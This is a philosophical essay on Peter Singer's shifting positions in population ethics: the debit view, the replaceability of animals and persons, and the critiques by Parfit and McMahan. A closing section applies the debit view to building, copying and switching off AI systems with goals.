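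Persson's objection to the phrase "the experience as a whole" in the 1993 edition is a more serious threat to Singer's answer. If a desirable experience could raise Ben's entry above zero, enough people like him could make up for the loss of Anna. Singer's 2011 wording blocks this because it ties the value of a new desire to the desires someone already has, and Ben has none before he exists.

### Mice and cows

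Singer's argument does not protect merely conscious beings. Suppose mice are merely conscious, and we kill some in their sleep and replace them with the same number of new mice. Singer writes that for such beings "birth and death cancel each other out".

Killing a sleeping mouse leaves no debit. The mouse loses its future pleasure, but the new mouse's pleasure makes up for that. Unlike the mouse, Anna has desires about the future, which her killer thwarts.

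David Sztybel objected that a simple animal has an interest in its future happiness whether or not it can think about the future. He pointed out that we give a dog an anaesthetic before surgery even though the dog doesn't understand what it is for. Singer replied that the anaesthetic serves a present preference to get away from pain. He doubted that a being without preferences about the future has an interest in continued life unless a possible being has, in the same sense, an interest in coming into existence. He stressed that he was not claiming that dogs lack preferences about the future.

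Lori Gruen, another commentator on the 2011 extract, doubts that the category contains many of the animals people eat. A cow that sets off for greener grass wants to get there, and killing her painlessly on the way frustrates that desire. Gruen thinks the cow has a derivative interest in living, even if she has no concept of life or death, because she can only get what she wants by staying alive. Gruen says the same of a chicken crossing a road, and of a puppy or an infant that wants someone to cuddle it.

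Singer accepted much of this. He told Gruen that he had shifted his position between the second and third editions and now acknowledged that beings differ by degree, without a sharp cut-off, in how far they can anticipate the future. The third edition discusses studies of scrub jays that appear to plan ahead. He said that killing an animal with the kind of foresight Gruen describes would be wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future.

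If the cow differs from Anna only in degree, then as far as preferences go she is just as irreplaceable, although much less is at stake. Suppose her wish to reach the grass has a strength of 1. If we kill her on the way, we leave a debit of 1, and no number of new cows can cancel it by satisfying their own desires. To justify replacing her, we would have to say that a new cow's pleasure can outweigh the debit, and it is then hard to see why enough pleasure could not outweigh Anna's. A farmer might avoid the problem by waiting until the cow has eaten and fallen asleep, but whether that would work depends on how long her desires last, which Gruen calls an empirical question.

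According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Tatjana Višak thinks utilitarians can and should reject replaceability even for animals with no future-directed interests. McMahan accepts that such animals are replaceable but denies that Singer can prove it with Parfit's example of the two women. In that example, each woman has one child whatever she does, whereas replacing an animal changes how many individuals will ever exist.

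McMahan shows why this matters by comparing saving a 20-year-old, who will live to 80, with creating an additional person who will live to 60. Each choice provides sixty years of good life, but it is difficult to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. McMahan notes that Parfit never claimed they were. Parfit thought that we have as strong a reason to create someone who will live to 80, instead of a different person who will live to 60, as we have to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80.

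### Can anything outweigh a debit?

Even if newcomers' satisfied preferences add nothing, something else might outweigh the debit that Anna's killer leaves. Francis therefore thought Singer's reply to Hart was partial unless debits had "a kind of absolute moral weight", which she found implausible.

Singer briefly agrees that credits can outweigh debits. Further down the same page, he says he was making only the limited point that we do not make up for killing a being simply by creating another whose life is *as good*. He thinks this defeats the replaceability argument about animals raised for food, presumably where they have future-directed preferences. But he admits it does not rule out killing one being to replace it with another that will have "a much better life".

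This admission is hard to explain with the debit view alone. Ben's preferences add at most zero value however good his life is, so Singer must be allowing for another kind of value, such as Ben's pleasure, that can outweigh the thwarting of Anna's wish to live. He therefore already accepted in 2011 that value that doesn't depend on preferences could, at least in principle, justify some replacements.

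The preferences of people who already exist can also outweigh Anna's. Zuolo makes this point against the 1993 edition, which he regards as Singer's most coherent attempt at a preference-based argument. He argues that Singer cannot rule out in theory that one self-conscious being has preferences that are stronger than another's and that only killing the other would satisfy. Frey similarly imagined in 2011 that millions of people come to desire your death intensely. Satisfying their desires might outweigh your debit even if nobody replaced you.

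This objection limits what Singer can achieve with his reply to Hart, though it does not show that the reply fails, since the reply concerns newly created preferences. Suppose a couple desperately want a child and can have one only if Anna dies. The child's preferences add nothing, but the couple's wish already exists, and satisfying it cancels a debit. If their wish is stronger than all of Anna's put together, then on the debit view it is better to replace her.

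A utilitarian can object to killing because of the fear and grief it causes, which would usually be enough to make it wrong. But these side-effects largely disappear if nobody finds out. Zuolo concludes that Singer cannot solve the old utilitarian problem of prohibiting secret killings, and that Singer's later turn to hedonistic utilitarianism does not help. The difficulty there is "esoteric morality", the idea that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Ordinary rules strictly forbid killing, but Zuolo thinks Singer has not ruled out that esoteric principles would often override them.

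### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan turns the problem of outweighing into a dilemma for the whole 2011 theory. If the joys of a happy child's life can outweigh the debits it leaves, as Singer needs them to, then the joys of enough new lives can also outweigh the debit from killing Anna.

Singer could prevent this by giving preference-dependent value lexical priority, so that preference-independent value would matter only between outcomes with equal preference-dependent value. No amount of joy in new lives could then make up for thwarting Anna. But joy could not make up for a happy child's unsatisfied desires either, so it would be wrong to create the child. On McMahan's argument, Singer has to accept either that persons are replaceable or that having children is wrong.

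One might hope to avoid both results by giving debits a great deal of weight without making them absolute. Let *v* be the preference-independent value in each new life, and *u* the debit it leaves. Let *V* be the preference-independent value Anna loses if someone kills her, and *d* the net debit from her death. Finally, let *w* be the number of units of preference-independent value we need to outweigh one unit of debit. Creating one person then adds *v* − *wu*, while killing Anna costs *V* + *wd*. With *n* newcomers, the replacement is an improvement if

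*n*(*v* − *wu*) > *V* + *wd*.

Suppose each newcomer's life contains 60 units of value and leaves a debit of 5, as in the example of the happy child. Anna's remaining life would have contained 40 units. Killing her increases her debit from 3 to 30, so *d* is 27.

| Weight of a debit (*w*) | Value of creating one person | Cost of killing Anna | Newcomers needed to justify it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
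| 1 | +55 | 67 | 2 |
| 10 | +10 | 310 | 32 |
| 11 | +5 | 337 | 68 |
| 12 | 0 | 364 | no number is enough |
| 20 | −40 | 580 | no number is enough |

Giving debits more weight protects Anna better, but it also makes creating happy people less valuable. If creating each newcomer is good, enough newcomers would justify killing her, so the view can rule out killing her for any number of newcomers only if creating a happy person is at best neutral. A weight of exactly 12 solves the problem only for newcomers whose lives are like Ben's, because creating a somewhat happier person would still be good, and enough such people would justify killing Anna.

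The dilemma is slightly weaker than McMahan suggests. Even if preference-dependent value had lexical priority, a couple's strong wish for a child could outweigh the child's debit, because their wish is also a preference. Having children would therefore not always be wrong, but it would be wrong whenever existing people's wishes were too weak to outweigh the debit, no matter how joyful the child's life would be.

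McMahan also assumes that the value of additional lives adds up without limit. Suppose instead that the first newcomer adds 60 units of value, the next 30, the next 15 and so on. If a debit has a weight of 5, each newcomer's unsatisfied desires subtract 25. Creating the first two people is good, since they add 35 and 5, but creating the third subtracts 10. The total gain never exceeds 40, and killing Anna subtracts 175, so creating new people could not justify killing her. This avoids the dilemma for a nearly empty world. But in a world with enough people, having another happy child would again be wrong unless someone's existing wishes outweighed the loss. Singer would also have to explain why the third person's joy matters less than the first person's.

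McMahan also sees a difficulty in combining the 2011 theory with Parfit's view of the two women. Suppose we can either give an existing person a benefit she wants or ensure that a better-off child is born instead of a different child, and the difference in well-being is the same in both cases. Parfit thought the reasons for the two choices were equally strong. But on the theory McMahan attributes to Singer, the existing person's preference makes the reason to benefit her stronger. Singer relies on Parfit's example to show that possible people count, but on his own theory the same benefit counts for less when it comes from choosing who will exist.

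### Interests and constraints against killing

McMahan wants to keep the idea that some beings are replaceable and persons are not, but he explains it without the debit view. On his account, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and on how strongly the being is now psychologically connected to its future self at that time. Anna has a strong present interest in a future pleasure because she can anticipate it and will remember her present life when it comes.

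A newborn has only a very weak connection of this kind to its future self, but McMahan thinks it still has some interest in its future because the same mind will continue. He relies on a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which you learn that over the next hour you will lose all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits while remaining conscious, and that someone will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture. If so, the continuation of the same mind can justify some concern about the future, even without the desires and memories that make someone a person in Singer's sense.

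McMahan then claims that we have a stronger reason to give someone a benefit she already has an interest in than to produce the same benefit by creating someone new. A person usually has a very strong interest in living, so the reason not to kill her will almost always outweigh the reason to create another person. A newborn's interest in living is weak, so McMahan thinks the reason to create a better-off child can override it when only one of them can live, particularly if the newborn has a condition that would make its life unusually short or poor in quality.

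This view allows satisfied desires to have value. The novelist who finishes her book can be better off for having wanted to write it. But stronger reasons alone do not make Anna irreplaceable. If killing her were necessary for a very large number of excellent lives to begin, those lives together could still outweigh her interest. McMahan calls this the problem of numbers and gives it as one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

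McMahan therefore adds constraints against harming and killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. Such a constraint forbids an act even when the act would produce a better result. He thinks that constraints vary in strength with a being's moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities, and that there may be no constraint against killing a fetus. Even the constraint against killing a person is not absolute, so replacing her might be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, but McMahan is satisfied if it is never permissible in practice.

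The constraint against killing explains why we may not kill Anna, but it does not apply if we fail to save her. Suppose she is dying of a disease, and a hospital can spend its money either on curing her or on fertility treatment that will lead to a thousand new lives. The hospital would not kill her by funding the fertility treatment. Leaving aside the wishes of the couples who want children, only her stronger interest counts against that choice, and McMahan has already allowed that enough new lives can outweigh such an interest. Anyone who thinks the hospital must save her, however many people it could help to create, needs a reason other than the constraint against killing.

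McMahan also suggests a view that would have been closer to Singer's. Singer could drop the debit view, treat satisfying a preference as a positive good, and count only preferences that exist independently of our choice. He could keep impersonal reasons to create happiness and avoid creating misery, but give them less weight than reasons based on existing preferences. Ben's satisfied preferences would then add nothing because his existence depends on our choice, and his unsatisfied preferences would no longer count against creating him.

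McMahan says that, without constraints, this view would still permit killing an innocent person to make way for enough well-off people, or even enough well-off animals. That follows if reasons based on preferences only have more weight than other reasons. If they had lexical priority, no number of newcomers could justify killing Anna, and having happy children would still be good when it thwarted no existing preference. So Singer could escape the dilemma by accepting lexical priority once he gave up the debit view. But lexical priority would be very hard to accept, because an existing person's wish for a slightly cheaper flight would take precedence over preventing any amount of misery among people whose existence depended on what we did, unless some other existing preference opposed that wish.

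Singer has not tried to rescue the 2011 combination. In the December 2025 foreword, he concedes its difficulties and says that ten years earlier he would have answered his critics in detail, explaining where he could defend his views and where he needed to change them. He now invites younger philosophers who sympathise with his work to do this instead. In the foreword, he does not single out the debit view or propose another answer to Hart.

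## Did Singer ever settle between the total and the prior-existence view?

Singer has not settled on either view. He defended a form of the prior-existence view in 1976 and called that view "clearly not adequate" in 2011, but he never fully accepted the total view. In 2023 he was still unsure whether it is good to create happy animals.

Over the same years, Singer changed his mind about what is good for a being. In 1976 he wrote about happiness, in 1993 he relied on preferences, and he later became a hedonistic utilitarian. These changes are separate from his doubts about whose good counts.

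### The happiest lives, up to a fixed number

Singer defended the prior-existence view early on in "A Utilitarian Population Principle", which Bayles published with Parfit's reply in *Ethics and population* (1976). One problem for the view is that different policies lead to different people being born, so the existence of almost everyone in the distant future depends on what we do. But whatever policy we adopt, at least a certain number of people will be alive at a given time. Singer proposed to judge each policy by how happy that number of people would be, even if they would be different people under each policy.

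If a policy leads to more people than this number, we have to decide which of them to count, and Singer chose the happiest. So if one policy would give an island a million people and another two million, we compare everyone under the first policy with the happiest million under the second. Parfit concedes that this may look grossly unfair to the worst off. He suggests Singer could reply that if we counted the least happy million instead, we might have to say that people with lives worth living, who affect nobody else, should never have been born.

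The principle works well when the number of people is the same either way. For example, if we compare waiting with not waiting, it implies that Parfit's second woman should have waited, because the later child would have been better off than the one she had. Parfit's main objection concerns policies that lead to different numbers of people. He assumes that a larger population has a lower average quality of life, but that its more fortunate half is better off than the average person in a population half the size. The figures below are illustrative.

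| Population | Happier half | Less happy half | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: 1 million | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| B: 2 million | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| C: 4 million | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Parfit complains that Singer conflates two versions of the principle. On one version, we count only as many people as will exist under either of the two policies. To compare A with B, we count a million people. The happiest million in B average 95 and the million in A average 90, so B is better. To compare B with C, we count two million. The happiest two million in C average 80 and the people in B average 75, so C is better. But to compare C with A, we count a million again, and A is better, with an average of 90 against 80. Each population is worse than one of the others, so we cannot use the principle to choose among them.

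Singer had noticed that his principle could lead to a circle like this. He explained that this happens because we count different people in each comparison, and he hoped the problem would not come up in practice. Parfit accepts the explanation but doesn't share the hope, because nothing in his own example is far-fetched. He also thinks a moral principle must at least avoid such circles.

On the other version, we always count only as many people as there would be in the smallest population that any available policy would produce, which is a million here. B then scores 95, A scores 90 and C scores 80, so the ranking is not circular and we should choose B. The drawback is that the less happy half of B no longer counts, so it would make no difference if they lived at a level of 30 instead of 55.

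The next generation has to choose again. If a population cannot shrink, as Singer assumed, the smallest possible population is now two million. The happiest two million in C average 80, and repeating B would give an average of 75, so the second generation should choose C. By the same reasoning, the third generation should double the population again. If every generation follows the principle, the population keeps growing while quality of life keeps falling. Parfit calls this embarrassing because Singer had rejected the total view to avoid a very similar conclusion.

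Singer considered fixing the number once and for all, but rejected the idea. Parfit agrees with the rejection, because most people would become "second-class citizens" whose welfare was entirely subordinate to that of an elite. Singer also considered forbidding the first step, from A to B, because of where it leads. Parfit replies that the principle recommends this step, so Singer needs a reason to forbid it other than its conflict with the principle's later recommendations.

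Supposing that populations can shrink does not help either. Parfit argues that the problem disappears only if the most restrictive policy available is to have no children at all. But then the smallest possible future population is zero, so there is nobody to count.

Parfit's reply is a strong objection to Singer's principle, though not to every possible form of the prior-existence view. Singer had ended his paper by saying he thought its problems could be solved, but in the notes to the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics* he says Parfit persuaded him to change his mind.

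### One view for persons and another for mice

Singer did not immediately replace the prior-existence view with the total view. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1980), he tentatively suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to self-conscious ones. On this suggestion, a new mouse's pleasure can make up for the pleasure a dead mouse has lost, but a new person's happiness cannot make up for the death of someone like Anna.

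The suggestion protects persons from replacement, but it applies the prior-existence view to the beings in Parfit's examples. The woman who would not wait was choosing between two possible children, either of whom would have become a person. If the prior-existence view applies to persons, neither child's future gives us grounds to criticise her.

Applying the total view to mice and the prior-existence view to people also leads to odd results. Suppose a couple can use their spare room and savings either to raise a happy child or to breed a few hundred happy mice. The mice's future pleasure would be a reason to breed them, but the child's future happiness would be no reason to have her. It is hard to see why the happiness of possible mice should matter if the happiness of possible people does not.

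Singer's suggestion can explain why it is wrong to create a miserable child but there is no duty to create a happy one only if the miserable child dies before it becomes self-aware. The total view then applies to that child, so its misery is a reason not to conceive it. The happy child will become a person, so the prior-existence view applies to her and her happiness is no reason to conceive her. If the miserable child would instead live to thirty and come to understand its situation, it too would become a person, and its misery would no longer count against conceiving it. But thirty years of misery that a child comes to understand are surely a stronger reason not to conceive it than two years of misery that it never understands.

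### One view for every sentient being

By 1993 Singer thought that a preference utilitarian could do without this division. In 1980 he had protected persons by limiting whose good counts. He now hoped to protect them by appealing only to what is good for them, including the satisfaction of their wish to live, so he no longer needed to ignore the interests of possible persons.

This was an improvement in at least one respect, because Singer no longer had to value the happiness of possible mice while ignoring that of possible people. But it made his position depend heavily on his reply to Hart, and therefore on a ledger he thought needed revision. In the preface to the second edition, he admitted that he was still not entirely satisfied with his treatment of choices about bringing beings into existence.

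Singer returned to the subject in "Possible Preferences", an essay in the 1998 collection edited by Fehige and Wessels. The essay, in which he discusses Hart, is part of a symposium on actions that affect which preferences will exist, such as conceiving a child or killing someone. Hare and McMahan also contributed to the symposium. The publication date is a poor guide to how Singer's position developed, because the collection grew out of a conference held in June 1992, and most contributors discussed their papers before revising them for the book. The essay may therefore have originated while Singer was preparing the second edition.

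### Business As Usual

In the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer says that the passages on whether a new life can make up for a death had caused him "the greatest philosophical uncertainty" of any in the book. He could no longer say with any confidence that preference utilitarianism alone gave a satisfactory answer, and he calls this the most significant philosophical change in the edition. His chapter on killing leaves the choice between the total and prior-existence views open because both have counterintuitive consequences. He rejects the prior-existence view only in the next chapter, partly because of an example about climate policy.

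Singer adapted the example, the choice about burning the cheapest fuel, from one of Parfit's. We can go on as we are, which he calls Business As Usual, or choose Sustainability, under which we quickly stop using fossil fuels, travel less, eat less meat and develop different industries. Sustainability leaves the next few generations slightly worse off and greatly benefits later ones, who will be different people depending on which policy we choose.

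Singer imagines that we choose Business As Usual and leave a document for the people of the twenty-third century, in which we explain that they would not have been better off if we had chosen Sustainability, because they would never have existed. Since their lives are still worth living, they seem to have no complaint. Suppose these are the only two policies available and the figures are as follows.

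| Policy | 10 billion people who will exist either way | 50 billion later people, different under each policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business As Usual | 82 each | 40 each |
| Sustainability | 80 each | 80 each |

On the prior-existence view, only the people who will exist either way count, so Business As Usual is better by 820 billion to 800 billion. On the total view, Sustainability is better by 4,800 billion to 2,820 billion. Singer thinks choosing Business As Usual would surely be wrong, and he concludes that the prior-existence view leaves out "something vital".

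The philosopher Joel Marks, commenting on the extract that Singer published online, doubted that such examples matter in practice. He wrote that in a few decades everyone alive will owe their existence to Hitler, and none of us thinks that this is a reason to support dictators. This suggests that a policy is not justified just because people owe their existence to it. But Hitler's victims already existed when he harmed them, so a defender of the prior-existence view can easily condemn him. She would find it much harder to condemn Business As Usual, because the people who have worse lives under it would not have existed under the other policy.

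Narveson rejected Singer's judgement that Business As Usual is wrong. He argued that future people cannot reciprocate, so we cannot make agreements with them and have no duties to them. Singer answered that Narveson was consistent, but that the same reasoning would leave us with no duties to people with profound intellectual disabilities who could not reciprocate and had no relatives to care about them. This makes Narveson's defence of Business As Usual much less attractive, though it doesn't refute him.

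The climate example is an objection only to the form of the prior-existence view that counts particular people. Singer's 1976 principle would favour Sustainability, because the population is the same size under both policies and happier on average under Sustainability. Parfit defeated that principle with a different example, about populations of different sizes. A defender of the prior-existence view would need a version that gives acceptable answers in both examples.

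Because the number of people is the same under both policies, the example also doesn't show that it is good to create additional happy people. Singer considers another option, "Party & Go", in which people alive now enjoy themselves and leave no later generations. Nobody who will exist anyway has to be worse off, so it is hard to object to this option on the prior-existence view. The debit view provides no objection either, since people who never exist leave no debits. Singer objects that the lives of future people could have value that does not depend on preferences. This brings him considerably closer to the total view, because he now regards the absence of happy people as a loss.

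Singer still wanted to deny that self-aware beings are replaceable. Leslie Francis saw a tension here. If climate policy should take possible people into account, she asked, why should it matter so much in killing that the victim already exists? And if existing beings matter in a way that possible ones do not, why doesn't the argument for Sustainability fail?

Singer can answer that possible people's pleasure, love and knowledge count, but that only an existing person has a wish to live that killing her would thwart. This answer is consistent, but enough new lives might still outweigh that wish, which is the difficulty Singer conceded in his 2025 foreword.

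Even in 2011, his defence of this combination was modest. He wrote that nobody had yet found a view that most philosophers considered even tolerably satisfactory, and that any new suggestion would inevitably have some counterintuitive results. He recommended his own because its difficulties might be less serious than those of the alternatives. He also acknowledged that giving up a theory based on a single value was a disadvantage.

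### Pleasure and possible people

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonistic utilitarianism. Singer thus returned to a theory with a single value, pleasure. This avoids the problem of weighing pleasure against preferences but does not settle whose pleasure counts.

Hedonism also makes it harder to find a position between the two views. In 2011 Singer could count the happiness of possible people and still give separate weight to Anna's wish to live. A hedonist gives that wish no weight of its own, so apart from its effects on other people, her death is bad only because she loses future pleasure. Suppose she would have had 40 more units of pleasure and a newcomer would have 60. Replacing her is an improvement of 20 on the total view but a loss of 40 on the prior-existence view. Whether a hedonist thinks she is replaceable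 therefore depends almost entirely on which of the two views he accepts.

The book discusses this choice briefly, in connection with human extinction. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people who find the prior-existence view more plausible should allow for the possibility that they are mistaken. They might give a possible future life a tenth of the value of a similar existing life. Reducing the risk of extinction could still do a great deal of good, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. If extinction would prevent a trillion lives, for example, those lives would together count as much as 100 billion existing ones.

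This is a sensible way to make decisions while one is unsure, but it is not an argument for either view. If we applied it to killing, the discount would raise the number of newcomers needed to justify killing someone, but existing people would still be replaceable. A newcomer's 60 units of pleasure would count as 6, so seven newcomers would count as 42, which is more than the 40 that Anna would lose.

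Singer was still undecided in *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), where he returned to Leslie Stephen's argument that eating bacon is good for pigs. He recalls that he rejected it in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975) because he thought it was nonsense to speak of benefiting a being that does not exist, but he had since become less sure. He reasons that if we can harm a child by conceiving it when its life will be short and painful, it seems that we can also benefit one by creating it, unless someone can explain why the two cases differ.

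Singer says he remains in doubt whether it is good to create beings who will probably live happily, and whether doing so can justify killing them. Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen who had three happy years ahead of her, and replaces her with a hen who will live three equally happy years. Someone could think it good that the new hen exists and still think the farmer wronged the old one, because the new hen's life does nothing to satisfy the old hen's interest in her own future.

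This position is harder for Singer to hold now that he is a hedonist. If pleasure is all that matters, and a new hen's pleasure counts as much as an existing hen's, the exchange leaves things no worse, apart from its effects on others. He could say that a new hen's pleasure counts for less, but then two or three new hens might make up for killing the old one.

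## What would the debit view imply for building AI systems that have goals?

Singer does not seem to have applied the debit view to artificial intelligence, so any application is an inference from what he wrote about people and animals. In remarks published by Big Think, he said that the moral status we give robots would depend on the capacities we think they have, such as wants and enjoyments. He thought a robot that fetched things on command, and whose workings we fully understood, would have no moral status, but that a conscious robot would be different.

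### Whose goals count

The debit view applies to an AI system only if the system has preferences that matter morally. A training objective, the quantity developers adjust a system to raise or lower, does not by itself show that the system has such preferences.

Philosophers disagree about what more we would need to show. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if a preference is just whatever combines with beliefs to explain goal-directed behaviour, then digital minds could clearly have preferences, whether or not they were conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, assume that only a being with at least the potential for conscious experience could deserve the consideration we give humans. Singer's remarks about robots are closer to Schwitzgebel and Garza's position.

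The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Qureshi and Wiblin quote, thinks we might soon build systems with sophisticated agency and no conscious experience, and that it is very hard to know how to think about them. Their unsatisfied preferences could count as debits if agency is enough, but not if consciousness is necessary, even if the systems failed at everything they attempted. Most people doubt that present systems matter morally, though Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper *AI Wellbeing* as an exception. According to *Digital minds a quickstart guide*, neither cognitive science nor the philosophy of mind can yet settle the question.

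### Four systems

Suppose the preferences of the following four systems do matter. Each preference has a strength of 1, waiting doesn't count, and we leave out everyone else for now.

The first system wants someone to press a particular red button at least once (an example from Shulman and Bostrom), and an engineer presses it. The second wants to find every prime number, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. The third is an office assistant that runs as 1,000 copies, each of which satisfies 99 of its 100 preferences. The last is a research system with 100 preferences, and its owners switch it off when it has satisfied 60.

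| System | Debit view | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Button presser | 0 | +1 | no entry |
| Prime searcher | −1 | −1 | no entry |
| 1,000 office assistants | −1,000 | +98,000 | no entry |
| Research system, switched off early | −40 | +20 | no entry |

These scores are for the decision whether to build each system, so the prior-existence view again has no entries. Building nothing scores 0.

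The debit and total views agree about the prime searcher because it never gets what it wants. Suppose instead that it wants only the next prime, forms a new wish each time it finds one, and finds a million before its hardware fails. Its score on the total view rises to +999,999, while its debit is still 1. A developer who held the debit view could avoid that debit by building a system that wanted to find a million primes and then stop. More generally, the debit view favours goals that a system can fully achieve.

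On the debit view, creating 1,000 copies of the office assistant, each with all but one of its preferences satisfied, is twice as bad as creating one system with 500 preferences, none of them satisfied. On the total view, the copies score +98,000 and the frustrated system −500. Shulman and Bostrom expect that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until resources ran short, so the two views could come to disagree about very large numbers of minds. A developer has one advantage over a parent, because if she can find and remove the preference that will go unsatisfied before she makes the copies, she avoids all 1,000 debits at once.

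It is also unclear whether the copies count as one being or many. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If all the assistants were one person with one unsatisfied wish, the debit might be only 1.

### Switching a system off

Once the research system exists, its owners must also decide whether to keep it running, and the prior-existence view applies to that decision. Suppose that if they left it running, it would satisfy 30 more preferences and fail to satisfy the last 10.

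| Choice | Debit view | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave it running | −10 | +80 | +80 |
| Switch it off | −40 | +20 | +20 |

All three views give a reason not to switch the system off, but its owners could easily have stronger reasons to do so, for instance if it were dangerous.

The three views differ about replacing it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, under economic pressure, obsolete minds will often be erased and newer ones run on the same hardware. On the total view, if the newer system satisfies all 100 of its preferences, its +100 more than makes up for the loss of 60. On the other two views, the newer system's satisfied preferences don't make up for that loss, as with Ben and Anna.

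However, if the old system only wanted certain theorems proved, no matter by whom, its successor could prove them and cancel the debits. A developer might also build a system whose goals are all conditional, such as answering the mail well for as long as it is running, and which has no wish to keep running. Switching that system off would thwart none of its goals. The debit view therefore protects Anna much better than it protects a machine that cares only about results.

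### The people the systems work for

The debit view can still permit building systems with preferences, because their work may satisfy preferences that people already have and so cancel debits that would otherwise remain. Suppose a hospital's patients have 5,000 wishes that the office assistants could satisfy, such as wishes for earlier appointments. But ordinary software with no preferences of its own could do this work equally well.

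| Option | Debit view | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build nothing | −5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Build the 1,000 assistants | −1,000 | +103,000 | +5,000 |
| Use software without preferences | 0 | +5,000 | +5,000 |

On every view, building the assistants is better than building nothing. On the total view, the assistants are also far better than the software, because their own satisfied goals add to the sum. On the debit view, the software is better, because the assistants' satisfied goals add nothing and their unsatisfied ones leave a debit of 1,000. The two are equally good on the prior-existence view.

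The patients' wishes count only if they exist already. A company that uses advertising to make people want an artificial companion cannot count satisfying that desire in its favour.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistants matter morally. Their own preferences then contribute an expected −100 on the debit view and +9,800 on the total view. A developer who accepts the total view can therefore count the chance that her product has feelings and wishes in its favour, but on the debit view this chance can only count against it.

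Schwitzgebel and Garza give another reason for caution. If we create systems when it is unclear whether they deserve the same consideration as human beings, we may sacrifice people to save machines that have no interests, or mistreat beings that matter as much as we do. They therefore propose that we avoid creating such systems. The debit view strengthens the case for this policy because it implies that the systems themselves would gain nothing from being created that could justify the risk.

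### Is it good for a machine to get what we made it want?

Several philosophers who discuss designed preferences assume that satisfying them would benefit the machine. Shulman and Bostrom list "inexpensive preferences" as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, their term for beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. One of their examples is a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. Creating a billion minds with this preference would add the value of a billion satisfied preferences on the total view, but nothing on the debit view.

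Shulman and Bostrom treat the benefit as a consequence of the usual preference-based accounts of well-being, and don't argue against the neutrality claim. They do consider whether a wish about stars might be too idle to count. They answer that a designer could instead give digital minds strong desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those desires in virtual reality with few resources. This also makes Singer's view harder to defend, because the neutrality claim is much easier to believe about stars than about friendship.

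The debit view also leaves less room for offsetting suffering than some other asymmetric views. Shulman and Bostrom describe a position under which we have no duty to fill the future with happy beings but must keep its total welfare above zero. Someone who held this position might create happy minds to offset the suffering of others. On the debit view, new minds' satisfied preferences cannot offset that suffering, though new minds could help by relieving those who suffer.

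Steve Petersen comes closer to rejecting the neutrality claim outright. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he defended building intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. He developed the defence in *Designing People to Serve* by imagining a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people with any desires we choose. One of its buttons makes a person who loves doing laundry. Petersen thinks that if nudity came into fashion and the laundry ran out, we would have to supply this person with unnecessarily dirty clothes.

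The debit view supports Petersen on this point, because by then the person already wants to do laundry. But it gives us no reason to press the button and create that person. Creating someone who wants to do laundry and then dirtying shirts for them is much like making people thirsty so that we can offer them water. Petersen, by contrast, describes creating such a person as "adding a worthwhile life to the world".

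In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) applies the argument to robots designed for sex and concludes that their lives could be very good for them. The philosopher Mark Walker had objected that comparing a life of service with no life at all is like asking whether someone would prefer one punch or two, when we could just not punch him. Petersen replies that a better comparison is being kissed once when you might have been kissed twice. On the debit view, neither comparison fits, because a robot that gets everything it wants is neither harmed nor benefited as far as its preferences go.

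Petersen's example doesn't refute that view, since his robots also feel intense pleasure, which could be what makes their lives good. He distinguishes pleasure from the satisfaction of desires, but that doesn't show that acquiring a desire makes anyone better off.

Petersen's main conclusion, that we may build the robots without wronging them, can stand without the claim that they benefit. On the debit view, a robot with no frustrated desires has no grounds for complaint. The total view and the debit view can still disagree about which robot to build. Suppose a sculptor would satisfy 280 of her 300 preferences and a launderer all 100 of his. On the total view the sculptor is better, by +260 to +100, but on the debit view the launderer is better, by 0 to −20. Petersen allows that choosing the launderer instead might be wrong because it produces less well-being overall. Someone who accepts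 the debit view cannot say this based only on the sculptor's and launderer's preferences.

### Self-respect and autonomy

Petersen's critics mostly raise concerns that a ledger of preferences leaves out. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about "cheerfully suicidal AI servants", which would destroy themselves for our convenience. They propose that any system deserving human-level consideration should have enough self-respect to appreciate its own value, and the freedom to explore values other than the ones we give it.

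On the debit view, both proposals risk creating unsatisfied desires. A system that explores new values will form desires its designers did not plan for, and some will go unsatisfied. Suppose self-respect gives an AI servant a wish of strength 20 to be treated as an equal. If its owners ignore the wish, they leave a debit of 20 that a more servile machine would not have had, and if they honour it, they only bring the balance back to zero.

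In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a being that does not recognise its own moral worth, then changes it just enough that it does. He thinks this change makes the world better, ignoring any further effects. If he is right, acquiring at least one attitude is good in itself, whether or not the being then gets what it wants. This implies that the ledger omits something that can be good about a new mind, though it does not quite deny the neutrality claim, because recognising one's worth is more than having a desire.

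Schwitzgebel admits that the argument relies on intuition, and that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI servants. Someone who held the debit view and thought nothing else mattered would be less enthusiastic about that world, but would find nothing wrong with it.

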